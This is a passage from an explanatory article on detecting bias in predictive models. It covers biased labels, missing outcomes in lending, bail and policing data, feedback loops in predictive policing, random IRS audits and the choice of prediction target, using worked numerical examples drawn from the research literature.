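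Undetected reoffending could also account for an apparent bias. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk model from Pennsylvania sentencing records that overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. But the model would be calibrated for reoffending if 1,001 white reoffenders, or 6.9% of the total, had escaped rearrest. In that case, lowering white offenders' scores to match the arrest data could introduce a bias against Black offenders.

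Each figure is the smallest number of hidden reoffenders that could change the result, assuming they are placed where they would have the most effect. The figures show that the tests are fragile, but they don't establish that the results are wrong. Further assumptions, such as that police miss the same share of reoffenders at every score, would narrow the range but may be false. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduces these limits with a more general computational method and warns that unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security.

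### What a test against a proxy implies

An auditor who doesn't know how many records are wrong may still know how they were produced. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) use this kind of knowledge to work out what testing for sufficiency against a proxy implies about the true outcome. Sufficiency requires that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome in every group.

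Their answer depends on whether the proxy is an effect of the true outcome or a cause of it. A diagnosis, for example, is an effect of having a disease. This kind of proxy is unbiased if people with the same true outcome have the same chance of a positive record in every group. High blood pressure is a possible cause of a later stroke, so a hospital might use it as a proxy for future strokes. This kind of proxy is unbiased if people with the same record have the same chance of the true outcome in every group.

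| Proxy | If the model passes against the proxy | If the model fails against the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased effect | It passes on the true outcome, if the proxy is informative enough | It fails on the true outcome |
| Biased effect | It fails on the true outcome, barring a coincidence | No firm conclusion |
| Unbiased cause | It passes on the true outcome | It fails on the true outcome, barring a coincidence |
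| Biased cause | It fails on the true outcome, barring a coincidence | No firm conclusion |

When the effect is unbiased, the chance of a diagnosis depends only on the disease. So if equal shares of both groups have the disease at a given score, equal shares will have a diagnosis. If the shares with a diagnosis differ, then the shares with the disease must differ too. The "coincidences" are influences that happen to cancel out, and the faithfulness assumption described earlier rules them out. Mhasawade and colleagues leave the exact form of the assumptions to later work.

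If the proxy is biased, passing the test suggests that the model is biased too. In Obermeyer's study, Black and white patients with the same score had about the same medical costs. But Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, so Black patients must have been sicker than white patients with the same score.

Trying to pass such a test can make a model worse. Mhasawade and colleagues trained a model to predict cost, using synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released. Unlike the commercial algorithm, this model failed the test on cost, because white patients at the 55th percentile later had higher costs than Black patients with the same score. When the researchers added race as a feature, the gap in cost closed, which would have made the model look fairer to a developer who checked only cost, but the gap in chronic illness grew.

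The table is useful only if you know whether the proxy is biased. Mhasawade and colleagues' method for finding out requires at least one other proxy that is unbiased, and they leave open what to do without one.

### When more information makes a model worse

The dishonest bank discussed earlier discriminated by leaving out useful information. When labels are biased, adding information can also do harm, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) explain in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*.

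Suppose two people each have two arrests from last year. In North, police make an arrest for one offence in five, and in South for one in ten, so the person in North probably committed about 10 offences and the person in South about 20. Suppose also that people's offending tends to move halfway back towards an average of 12 offences, which is the same in both areas. These invented numbers give the following predictions for next year:

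| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated offences last year | 10 | 20 |
| Expected offences next year | 11 | 16 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.2 | 1.6 |

A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood will give the person in North the higher score, although the person in South is likely to commit more crimes. A model that uses only past arrests will score them equally, which is closer to the truth.

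The general condition follows from a little algebra. Let R be the score without the extra feature and R + D the score with it. If both scores are the best predictions of the record from their own features, D averages zero among people who are alike in all the other features. Among those people,

average of (R + D − T)² = average of (R − T)² + Var(D) − 2 Cov(D, T)

Var(D), the variance of the adjustment, is never negative, and Cov(D, T) is the adjustment's covariance with the true outcome. If the adjustment tends to go up when the true outcome goes down, the covariance is negative and the extra feature makes the prediction of T worse. From this, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a rule for scores that change linearly with the feature. A developer should leave out a feature if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is correlated with the record in one direction and with the true outcome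 in the other. If the record differs from the true outcome only by independent random error, more information generally helps.

A developer can usually calculate a feature's correlation with the record but not with the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had data on 25,918 felony arrests and still had to simulate reoffending. Their conclusion about whether to include the location of an arrest depended on how strongly they assumed neighbourhood affects crime.

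### How much harm biased labels do

Developers often respond to unequal performance by collecting more data on the group that fares worse. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, compared the harm from having too little data on a group with the harm from mislabelling it. They either removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data as they were and measured the gap in true positive rates between the groups. Some of their results, in percentage points, were:

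| Task and groups compared | Original data | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin conditions, light and dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Employment, white people and others | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| No reoffending (COMPAS), white and Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

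For X-rays, changing a fifth of women's positive labels did more harm than removing every woman from the training data. When a fifth of the labels were wrong, including the disadvantaged group in training usually brought no clear benefit, and in some datasets the gap between groups was smaller when that group was left out.

Label bias did the most harm where the other features revealed group membership. A model can distinguish men's chest X-rays from women's almost perfectly, so it can learn to miss disease specifically in women. In the employment data, the features predict race less accurately. The wrong labels also lowered the true positive rate for white people, which kept the gap between groups small.

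Ceccon and colleagues warn against using these results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest that developers save scarce, carefully labelled data on disadvantaged groups for testing, where it may be more useful than in training. The results depend on the original labels, which the researchers treated as correct. For COMPAS, those labels have the problems with rearrest described above, so the small effect there is hard to interpret.

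### Checking records against better ones

Obermeyer and colleagues detected label bias by using a second measure of the same need. This works if the second measure is unbiased or has a different bias from the first. If doctors overlook the same patients when they order tests and when they record diagnoses, comparing the two may not reveal the bias. Ceccon and colleagues advise developers to look for several possible labels and choose among them with help from experts in the field.

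A hospital without a second measure for everyone can check a random sample. Suppose independent doctors re-examine 200 of the 800 people in the second group who have no recorded need. On average they will find 25 people who need care, which implies that the records miss about 100, with a margin of error of about 32. The same check in the first group will find nobody. This method works only if the new doctors are right and the patients who come in are typical of the 800. The hospital would also have to re-examine some people with a recorded need to find any who don't need care.

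Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, use error rates from such a sample to correct a model during training. Write h for the model's estimate that a person truly needs care, m for the share of true cases in that person's group that the records miss, and f for the share of other people whom the records wrongly list. The chance that the records show a need is then

P(Y = 1) = h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f

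Training compares this figure, not h, with the records. In the hospital's second group, m is one third and f is zero, so a patient with a 60% chance of needing care has a 40% chance of a recorded need. The model can therefore learn from the false records without copying their error.

The error rates have to come from outside the biased data. A computer cannot reliably learn them together with the model, because 200 recorded cases could mean 200 true cases with no errors or 300 true cases with a third missing from the records. The estimates need not be perfect, though, since small mistakes in the assumed rate made little difference in a simulation with a true bias rate of 30%.

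Adriaensen and colleagues also tried the method on data about 856 students. In earlier research, people primed to be biased against boys had guessed from each student's details whether the student would pass an exam. The real exam results were known, so Adriaensen and colleagues could train models on the biased guesses and test them on the real results. Their method predicted the real results better than other ways of reducing bias, although they assumed the error rates were known. When they used the biased guesses for testing as well, the other methods wrongly appeared to do better.

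### Looking for errors without better records

Better records are often expensive or impossible to get, and tests against biased ones can mislead badly. Parikh and colleagues studied segmentation, in which software outlines an object in an image, such as a tumour on a scan. They took 30,000 pictures of faces with outlines that they treated as correct, shrank the outlines on some of the women's pictures, and trained models on the result. They measured accuracy as the overlap between the model's outline and the labelled one. When half the women's outlines were wrong, the gap in accuracy between men and women was 11.4 percentage points against the biased labels and 5.5 points against the correct ones. When three quarters were wrong, the gap fell to 10.0 points against the biased labels but rose to 17.0 against the correct ones.

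Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler effect". It probably happened because the model learned to draw smaller outlines for women as more of the labels were too small, so its outlines matched the labels better and the faces less well. Training the model to have equal error rates against the biased labels didn't help. When half the women's labels were wrong, the true gap was 5.7 points with this constraint and 5.5 without it.

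The researchers then looked for the wrong labels without using the correct ones. Their method, confident learning, trains a model on part of the data, applies it to the rest and counts the places where a high-confidence prediction differs from the label. The suspected error rate for women rose from 3.1% with no added errors to 9.3% when a quarter of the outlines were wrong and 15.0% when half were, while the rate for men stayed at about 3%. But when all the women's outlines were wrong, the signal weakened because the model had learned the error. A high suspected error rate can also mean that a group's images are harder to judge. In photographs of skin lesions, the rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers added any errors, and they could not tell from this method how much of this came from bad labels.

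Influence functions look for wrong labels by tracing a model's mistakes back to its training data. They estimate how the loss, a measure of the model's error, would change on a test case k if a training example j counted slightly more:

influence of j on k ≈ −∇L(k) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(j)

Here ∇L, the gradient of the loss, describes how the loss changes with small changes in the model's parameters, and H describes how the training loss curves around its minimum. A positive value means the training example makes the mistake worse, possibly because its label is wrong.

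*Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) tested this on handwritten digits after relabelling 20% of the nines as fours. A cut-off on the influence score flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. The method was much less effective on chest X-rays in which 20% of the positive labels for one disease had been changed. In one example, only three of the ten training images that contributed most to a mistake had wrong labels. Part of the reason may be that the larger model required a cruder approximation of H.

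This approach assumes that the test labels are correct, since it starts from cases the model got wrong. If the same doctors labelled the training and test images, a model that copied their mistakes would appear correct. Jørgensen and colleagues also changed randomly chosen labels, whereas real doctors may consistently miss the same kind of patient, a pattern that is easier for a model to learn.

Ceccon and colleagues propose a "Data Bias Profile", a short summary of a dataset's possible biases that can be made without correct labels. To look for label bias, it measures how often a model scores a random person with a positive label higher than a random person with a negative one, both within each group and between groups, and averages the differences. In nearly all the researchers' datasets, this measure rose as they changed more labels, but it barely changed for COMPAS. It has no threshold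 for deciding when label bias is too high. It also assumes that correct labels would be about equally easy to predict in both groups, so a real difference between the groups can look like label bias.

This measure would be zero for the hospital because it depends only on how often the model flags people with and without a recorded need, and those rates are 80% and 10% in both groups. Confident learning and influence functions would also detect little, because they work only if the model treats patients with an unrecorded need differently from healthy ones, and this model flags 10% of both.

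## Sample bias: people missing from the data

Sample bias occurs when the people in the data differ from the people the system makes decisions about, and the mismatch varies between groups. *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that developers almost never train a system on a sample of the same population it will be used on. An auditor's chance of finding the resulting fault depends mostly on whether the test data have the same gaps as the training data.

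### Gaps in training data and in test data

If a group is scarce only in the training data, a test set that represents everyone will reveal the problem. When Ceccon and colleagues removed a whole group from training but kept it in the test data, the gap in true positive rates widened for three of the five tasks described earlier.

A dataset can also contain plenty of people from a group but an untypical selection of them. Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, study data in which people with one outcome are more likely to appear than similar people with the other. If p is the true chance of the outcome for people with features x, and the skewed selection multiplies the odds by Δ, then the chance in the data is

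P(Y = 1 | X = x, in the data) = Δp / (Δp + 1 − p)

Suppose 20% of a group of defendants reoffend, and Δ is 2. In the training data, 33% of them reoffend, so the model will overestimate their risk. In a representative test set, only 20% reoffend, so the auditor will see that the predictions are too high. An audit method called Bias Scan searches combinations of attributes, such as race, sex and age, for the subgroup whose risk the model overestimates most. Ravishankar and colleagues prove that, with enough data, Bias Scan will almost certainly detect any Δ above 1.

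The proof assumes that the test data are unbiased. If the same skewed process produced the test set, 33% of the group will be reoffenders in that set too, and the predictions will look accurate. Developers often create a test set by randomly setting aside part of their original dataset, so both parts have the same skew. To detect it, they need test data from another source.

### Loans that nobody made

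Sometimes no other source has the missing outcomes, because they never happened. A lender can find out whether people repay only by lending to them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty and uses the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether that person would fail to return.

Alexander D'Amour of Google DeepMind encountered this problem as a graduate student while advising a company that made very small loans. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025), he recalls that it was easy to check the model when it would have refused loans that the loan officers had approved, because the company knew how those loans had turned out. But if the officers had refused an applicant whom the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record.

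Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 800 would repay. Past loan officers approved twice as many people in group A as in group B. The lender now tests a new model on the loans those officers made.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by past officers | 600 | 300 |
| Of these, repaid | 540 | 280 |
| Repayers whom the model accepts | 486 (90%) | 252 (90%) |
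| Refused by officers, but would have repaid | 260 | 520 |
| Of these, accepted by the model | 130 (50%) | 130 (25%) |
| True positive rate among all 800 creditworthy people | 77% | 48% |

The lender can calculate only the first three rows, and on those the model passes a test of equal true positive rates. But it turns away more than half of the creditworthy people in group B and less than a quarter of those in group A. The lender cannot detect this from its records, because they would look the same if none of the people the officers refused would have repaid. In that case the true positive rate would be 90% in both groups.

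In group B, 93% of approved borrowers repaid, compared with 90% in group A. This might be because the officers demanded more of group B, but averages can also differ when everyone faces the same threshold, as in the earlier court example.

The same selection can push a model in the opposite direction. Suppose the officers approved people in group B only if they made an excellent impression at interview, and nobody recorded the impression. The approved borrowers in group B would then be safer than their files suggest. A model that can infer group membership may therefore underestimate the risk of group B applicants in general and approve too many of them. So an auditor cannot tell which group the new model favours just from knowing that past officers were prejudiced.

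### Fairness corrections on a skewed sample

One common way to make a model fairer is to give each group its own threshold and adjust the thresholds until the true positive rates match. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, examine what happens when a developer does this with only the people whom earlier decision-makers let through. The correction equalises the rates among those people, but a gap remains in the whole population:

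remaining gap = (true rate for A − measured rate for A) − (true rate for B − measured rate for B)

For the lender's model, this is (77 − 90) − (48 − 90), or 29 percentage points against group B.

Such a gap can arise if the officers gave group A the benefit of the doubt but approved people in group B only if their credit scores were excellent. The known repayers in group B then have much higher scores than most creditworthy people in the group. A threshold low enough to accept 90% of the known repayers is still too high for many other creditworthy people in group B. In group A the known repayers are more typical, so a threshold set the same way excludes a smaller share of the other creditworthy people. Kallus and Zhou call this difference "disparate benefit of the doubt" and prove that when it is large enough, the corrected model disadvantages the same group that the officers did.

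A simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, described by their number of bank accounts and late payments, illustrates this. Whatever threshold the developer chose for the advantaged group, the matching threshold for the disadvantaged group was higher than it would have been with data on everyone.

A lender that has kept the applications it refused may be able to correct for the missing people by reweighting. Each approved applicant counts as 1/q people, where q is the chance that officers approve someone with the same recorded features. If officers approved one in four people in group B with a single bank account, each approved applicant from that set counts as four. This works only if, among people with the same recorded features, those approved are as likely to repay as those refused. It fails if the officers relied on an unrecorded impression, or if some kinds of applicant never got a loan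 at all, because then there is nobody of that kind to reweight.

Kallus and Zhou also applied reweighting to records from New York's "stop, question and frisk" policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon. They set its thresholds so that, among people the police had stopped, it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. When they reweighted the records to match the population of each police precinct, the estimated share stayed at 11% for white people but rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people, 16% for people of other races and 20% for white Hispanic people.

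These estimates assume that, within each precinct and race, people the police stopped resemble other residents in everything else the model uses. That is doubtful, since officers generally stop people who seem suspicious to them. The figures therefore give a better idea of how a correction can fail than of how much harm this model would have done.

### People the police did not stop

Data that leaves people out can hide discrimination by humans as well as by models. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) examines police records, which include people whom officers stopped but not those they saw and let pass. If race affects whom officers stop, the white and minority people in the records were not in comparable situations.

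Suppose officers see 1,000 white people and 1,000 people from a minority, all behaving in similar ways. In serious incidents they stop anyone, but they stop people for ambiguous behaviour only if they belong to the minority. With invented numbers:

| | White people | Minority people |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped in serious incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, met with force | 30 | 40 |
| Stopped for ambiguous behaviour | 0 | 200 |
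| Of these, met with force | 0 | 10 |
| Force per recorded stop | 30% | 17% |
| Force per person seen | 3% | 5% |

The officers are biased both in whom they stop and in how often they use force in serious incidents. But an analyst who has only the records of stops will find that the officers used force less often against the minority, and may conclude that they are biased against white people. The 200 needless stops, few of which led to force, lowered the minority's average. Controlling for more variables often doesn't solve this, because the records omit things such as how threatened an officer felt.

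Knox and colleagues reanalysed New York records that the economist Roland Fryer had used to study police use of force. When they ignored bias in the decision to stop someone, they estimated that police had handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race between 2003 and 2013. Accounting for that bias raised the estimate to about 56,000, and raised the estimated share of all uses of force against Black and Hispanic people that was discriminatory from 10% to 39%.

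These figures require an outside estimate of the share of stops of minority people that would not have happened if the person had been white. For Black people, the article put this share at 32%, based on earlier research. The researchers later published a correction to the values behind one table of estimates. The figures also depend on the assumptions that police record every use of force, that they never stop a white person in a situation where they would not stop a minority person, and that force is at least as likely in serious incidents as in discretionary stops. The second assumption could fail if officers suspect white people in a Black neighbourhood of buying drugs, but leaving out stops for suspected drug deals made little difference to the results.

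An analyst who knew how many white people and how many minority people the officers saw in comparable situations could calculate the last row of the table, which would remove much of the uncertainty. Some researchers have instead looked for encounters that officers could not select by race. One study compared traffic stops before and after dark, when it is harder to see who is driving. Another used road accidents, on the reasoning that officers cannot choose whose accident they attend.

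### Patrols that follow old records

All these comparisons begin when an officer sees someone, so they leave out decisions about where to send officers. Predictive policing software helps make those decisions. PredPol, for example, treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, which have aftershocks nearby. It raises its forecast for a place after each recorded incident, then lowers it over time.

Officers record many crimes only because they are present, so where the software sends them affects its future data. Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed this in the 2016 PredPol audit mentioned earlier, which simulated the software's use against drug crime in Oakland, California. They used health surveys to estimate where drug users lived. As the simulation added the crimes officers discovered to the data, the forecasts moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use and kept sending officers to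 the same places. Those places were predominantly Black neighbourhoods, according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019).

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains why this happens using a simple model of a city with two areas and one officer. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen at random with probability equal to its share of recorded crime. Any crime the officer finds there goes into the records, but crime in the other area goes unrecorded that day.

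Suppose the officer would find a crime on 10% of visits to East and 11% of visits to West. If West has a share s of the existing records, its expected share of new records is

0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s))

When the areas start with equal records, West gets 52% of the new ones, which matches its true share of the crime. But this raises West's share of the records, so the officer goes there more often. By the time West has 60% of the records, it receives 62% of the new ones. As long as both areas have records, West's share of the new records is larger than its share of the existing ones, so its share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that eventually all patrols go to West, although its crime rate is one percentage point higher. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the final split depends on chance and on how many records each had at the start.

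Comparing the forecasts with later records will not reveal the loop, because once every patrol goes to West, officers discover crimes only there, as the software predicted.

The researchers then used the Oakland data to compare the area with the most recorded incidents, 609, to a randomly chosen area that had 7. The estimated rates of drug use were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. Dividing patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would send 61% of them to the first area, but in the simulation that area ended up with all of them.

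Crimes that residents report can enter the records without a patrol, which weakens the loop but does not stop it. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and residents report crime at its true rate, Ensign and colleagues' formula implies that the busier Oakland area would get about 66% of patrols instead of 61%.

They propose correcting this by discarding a larger share of the crimes that officers discover in more heavily patrolled areas. If 90% of patrols go to one area and 10% to another, the city should randomly drop 90% of the crimes officers discover in the first and 10% of those they discover in the second. If crime rates are equal, officers discover nine times as many crimes in the first area, but the city keeps one in ten of those and nine in ten from the second, so both areas contribute equally to the data. Giving discoveries less weight where there are more patrols would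 have the same effect without discarding data. Crimes that residents report don't need this adjustment.

A city could apply the correction without changing the software, because only the input data change. Over 300 simulated years, PredPol's uncorrected forecasts varied wildly and did not settle at the right split. The corrected forecasts fluctuated around that split but were still noisy.

The correction removes the distortion caused by where officers go, but it assumes that they discover crime at its true rate once they are there. If they search people more aggressively in one neighbourhood, they will find more crime per visit, and the software will overestimate crime there relative to other neighbourhoods. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may not work in that case.

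### Random approvals and random tax audits

The most direct way to learn about people missing from the data is to approve some of them at random. Suppose the lender randomly selects 100 refused applicants from each group and approves them. On average, 65 will repay in group A and 74 in group B. The lender can then run its model on these applicants, and will find that it accepts about half of the repayers in group A and a quarter of those in group B. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance in samples of this size.

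This results in about 61 defaults, which hurt the borrowers as well as the lender. A court that released defendants at random would put other people at risk, and few people would accept that. Inspections are easier to randomise, since a random check of a restaurant or tax return usually causes only inconvenience.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns each year to measure how much tax people fail to report. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly 72,000 of these audits to investigate why Black taxpayers are audited more than others. Ordinary audits could not have been used for this, because they reveal errors only on the returns the IRS chose to examine.

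The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhoods. They then calculated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways. The first method weights each return by this probability, and understates the gap if Black taxpayers face more audits than other people with similar names in similar neighbourhoods. The second fits a straight line relating the probability to the audit rate, and overstates the gap if people with distinctively Black names face more audits for another reason, such as lower incomes. North Carolina voter records, which include race, suggested that both conditions hold, so the true gap should lie between the two results. These estimates imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

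The gap was largest among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers with low or middle incomes. The IRS selects most of these audits automatically and without using race. The researchers treated the random audits of people who claimed the credit as a small population in which they knew everyone's true errors, and calculated whom different selection rules would have picked:

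| How the IRS selects returns | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Most unreported tax, if known in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most unreported tax, as predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Most overclaimed credits, if known in advance | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Most overclaimed credits, as predicted by a model | 2.84% | 1.09% |

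If the IRS had looked for the most unreported tax of any kind, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others. The largest sums were usually hidden business income, and the people hiding it were disproportionately not Black. Looking for overclaimed credits mainly turns up errors about which children a taxpayer may claim, and these were more common on Black taxpayers' returns. The last row is close to actual practice, and public documents describe the main audit programme as a search for people who do not qualify for credits. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that this choice of target explains much of the gap, although the IRS keeps its exact method confidential.

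Changing the target would cost money, because auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The random audits are expensive too, because examiners check nearly every line of the return. They made up only about 2% of audits for 2014, and the researchers had to combine five years of them. Even these audits can miss errors, and if they miss more for one race than another, the comparison will be wrong.

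### Lenient and strict judges

Courts can't release people at random, but some assign cases to judges almost at random. A lenient judge releases people whom a stricter judge would have detained, and the court finds out what they do. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull use these differences between judges to estimate the average risk in each racial group, including defendants who were not released.

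If a judge released nearly everyone and her cases were a random sample of defendants, the rate of misconduct among the people she released would be close to the average for all defendants. No such judge exists, but a researcher can extrapolate from real ones. Suppose judges who release 60% of defendants see misconduct by 12% of them, those who release 75% see 15%, and those who release 90% see 18%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everybody gives an estimated rate of 20% for all defendants.

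With this average, an auditor can measure how judges treat low-risk people without knowing who all of them are. Out of 1,000 defendants, 800 would commit no misconduct. If the judges together release 750 people and 15% of them, about 112, commit misconduct, then the other 638 are among those 800, so the judges release about 80% of the people who would commit no misconduct. Repeating the calculation for another race shows whether judges release equally safe people at the same rate. An auditor can test an algorithm in much the same way by extrapolating separately for the defendants it would release and those it would detain.

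This method does not require courts to take extra risks, but it depends on assignments being close to random and judges differing enough in leniency. It also depends on the shape of the line beyond the most lenient judge. If misconduct rises faster among the last few defendants, the average risk will be higher than 20%, and such an error in only one racial group could create or hide a gap.

The "contraction" method of Lakkaraju and colleagues avoids extrapolation by testing a model only on defendants whom a lenient judge released. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a strict one releases 70 of 100 similar defendants, and 10 of those 70 fail to return to court. The researcher takes the 90 people whom the lenient judge released and removes the 20 whom the model considers riskiest. If only 7 of the remaining 70 failed to return, the model did better than the strict judge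 at the same release rate. But nobody knows how the model would have done with the 10 people whom the lenient judge detained.

### Trials and bounds

A lender can also test whether a model's advice leads officers to refuse fewer creditworthy applicants by randomising who gets the advice, while leaving every decision to the officers. D'Amour explains this method, which Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025. Suppose officers see a model's recommendations for a random half of 2,000 applicants. With the recommendations they approve 620 people who go on to repay, and without them 540. Because the split is random, both halves should contain about the same number of creditworthy people. So officers must have refused about 80 fewer of them when they saw the recommendations, even though nobody knows how many there were in total.

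The lender can repeat this calculation within each group to learn whether the model helps officers recognise good borrowers in group B. The calculation measures only the effect of the advice, so it does not show whether officers still treat the two groups differently.

The trial also doesn't determine how well the model would do alone, because the model may accept people whom every officer refused. It can only give bounds. If c is the cost of refusing a good borrower relative to the cost of lending to a bad one, then comparing the model with a single set of officers leaves a range of

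(1 + c) × (share of applicants whom the officers refused and the model would accept)

Applicants whom both the officers and the model would refuse don't affect the comparison. If the two mistakes are equally bad, and 15% of all applicants are people whom the officers refused but the model would accept, the range is 30 percentage points wide. Using both halves of the trial can narrow it, because each set of officers approves some people whom the other might have refused.

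Comparing groups is harder, since the true positive rate also depends on the creditworthy people whom both the officers and the model refuse. Suppose the lender's model accepts 150 of the 400 people whom officers refused in group A and 160 of the 700 in group B. The rate is lowest if everyone in this set whom the model accepts would default and everyone it rejects would repay, and highest in the opposite case:

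| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible true positive rate | 486/790 = 62% | 252/820 = 31% |
| Highest possible true positive rate | 636/690 = 92% | 412/440 = 94% |

The ranges overlap almost completely, so the lender can't tell which group fares worse. If the lender knew that at least 60% of the people officers refused in group B would have repaid, the highest possible rate for that group would fall to 412/700, or 59%. That is below the lowest possible rate for group A, so the model would have to be worse for group B. Randomly approving 100 people, as described above, would probably be enough to establish this.

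Guessing the missing outcomes is cheaper, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes this for cases where human experts consistently make the same decision. If every officer would refuse a certain kind of applicant, the developer can add such applicants to the training data as likely defaulters. This makes sense if the officers agree because they know something about risk, but if they share a prejudice against group B, the method will record creditworthy people as defaulters, and a later test against those records will count refusing them as correct.

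## Choosing what to predict

Suppose a lender has solved both of the problems described so far: its repayment records are accurate, and it has approved some applicants at random to learn whether those it used to refuse would repay. The choice of target, the outcome that the model learns to predict, can still bias its model.

A developer can choose a target that is the wrong thing to act on. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists "repayment or future salary" as the target that the US lending company Upstart uses to judge creditworthiness. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and 900 of each would repay. Because of unequal pay, 600 of the men and 400 of the women will earn more than £40,000 next year. To keep the example simple, earnings have no effect on repayment. A lender that predicts salaries perfectly and approves everyone above £40,000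 makes no errors when checked against salary records, but it approves 60% of the men who would repay and only 40% of the women. The care programme that predicted cost instead of illness made a similar mistake. A lender with repayment records can find this kind of bias by testing the model against repayment instead of salary.

Even the right target, accurately recorded, can reflect an injustice. Suppose women's lower pay leaves them less able to cover an emergency, so 950 of 1,000 men would repay a loan but only 850 of 1,000 women. A model that makes no errors in either group would approve 95% of the men and 85% of the women, giving an impact ratio of 0.89, above the warning line. Whether the gap is a bias depends on whether a lender may pass on the effects of unequal pay, a moral question that more repayment data cannot settle.

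### What makes a good employee

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. They call such a quality a construct, and construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures it. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply this idea to algorithms. They describe seven aspects of validity, each a matter of degree, and five are especially useful for choosing what to predict.

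An employer that wants to hire good salespeople might train a model on the number of sales each employee has made. Real hiring tools use targets like this. Wang and colleagues also mention one-year retention for flight attendants and average client ratings for tutors.

- Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers everything that matters about the construct and nothing else. Sales figures leave out politeness to customers and help given to colleagues.
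- Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other, trusted measures of the same thing. The employer could compare sales with managers' reviews. Agreement is reassuring only if the second measure doesn't share the first one's faults.
- Discriminant validity is lacking when a measure also picks up something else. If managers give men the wealthier districts, sales figures partly measure the districts.
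- Predictive validity means that a measure predicts related facts that did not go into it, such as whether customers come back. This differs from the usual accuracy check, which asks only whether the model predicts sales.
- Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. Rewarding sales alone may encourage staff to pressure customers.

Jacobs and Wallach illustrate several of these with US software that rates teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. One teacher received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. Another scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Schools that relied on such scores also encouraged teachers to teach to the test.

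Bias audits of hiring tools rarely examine the choice of what to predict. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, says that vendors advertise their audits but, as far as he knows, have never let independent auditors check whether the tools predict job performance. Retorio, a tool for assessing video interviews, gave the same video a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

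Checking validity can expose a target that is the wrong thing to act on, but it helps less when the target reflects injustice. If customers buy less from Black salespeople out of prejudice, a perfectly valid forecast of sales will still disadvantage Black applicants.

### Two assumptions about people and data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that judging an algorithm's fairness requires an assumption about how data relate to people. They start from the idea that a fair decision-maker treats similar people similarly, where "similar" means alike in the qualities that matter for the decision, such as a college applicant's ability or persistence. A college sees only imperfect signs of these qualities, such as test scores and school marks. Judging whether it treated similar applicants similarly therefore requires an assumption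 about how the signs relate to the qualities.

Friedler and colleagues find two such assumptions in earlier research. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the data represent people faithfully. If d(p, q) is the real difference between two people, and d̂(p, q) is the difference between them in the data, then for every pair of people

|d(p, q) − d̂(p, q)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small number, such as 0.01. The second assumption, "we're all equal", is that the relevant qualities have almost the same distribution in every group. Any large gap between groups in the data must then come from the way people were taught, tested or recorded.

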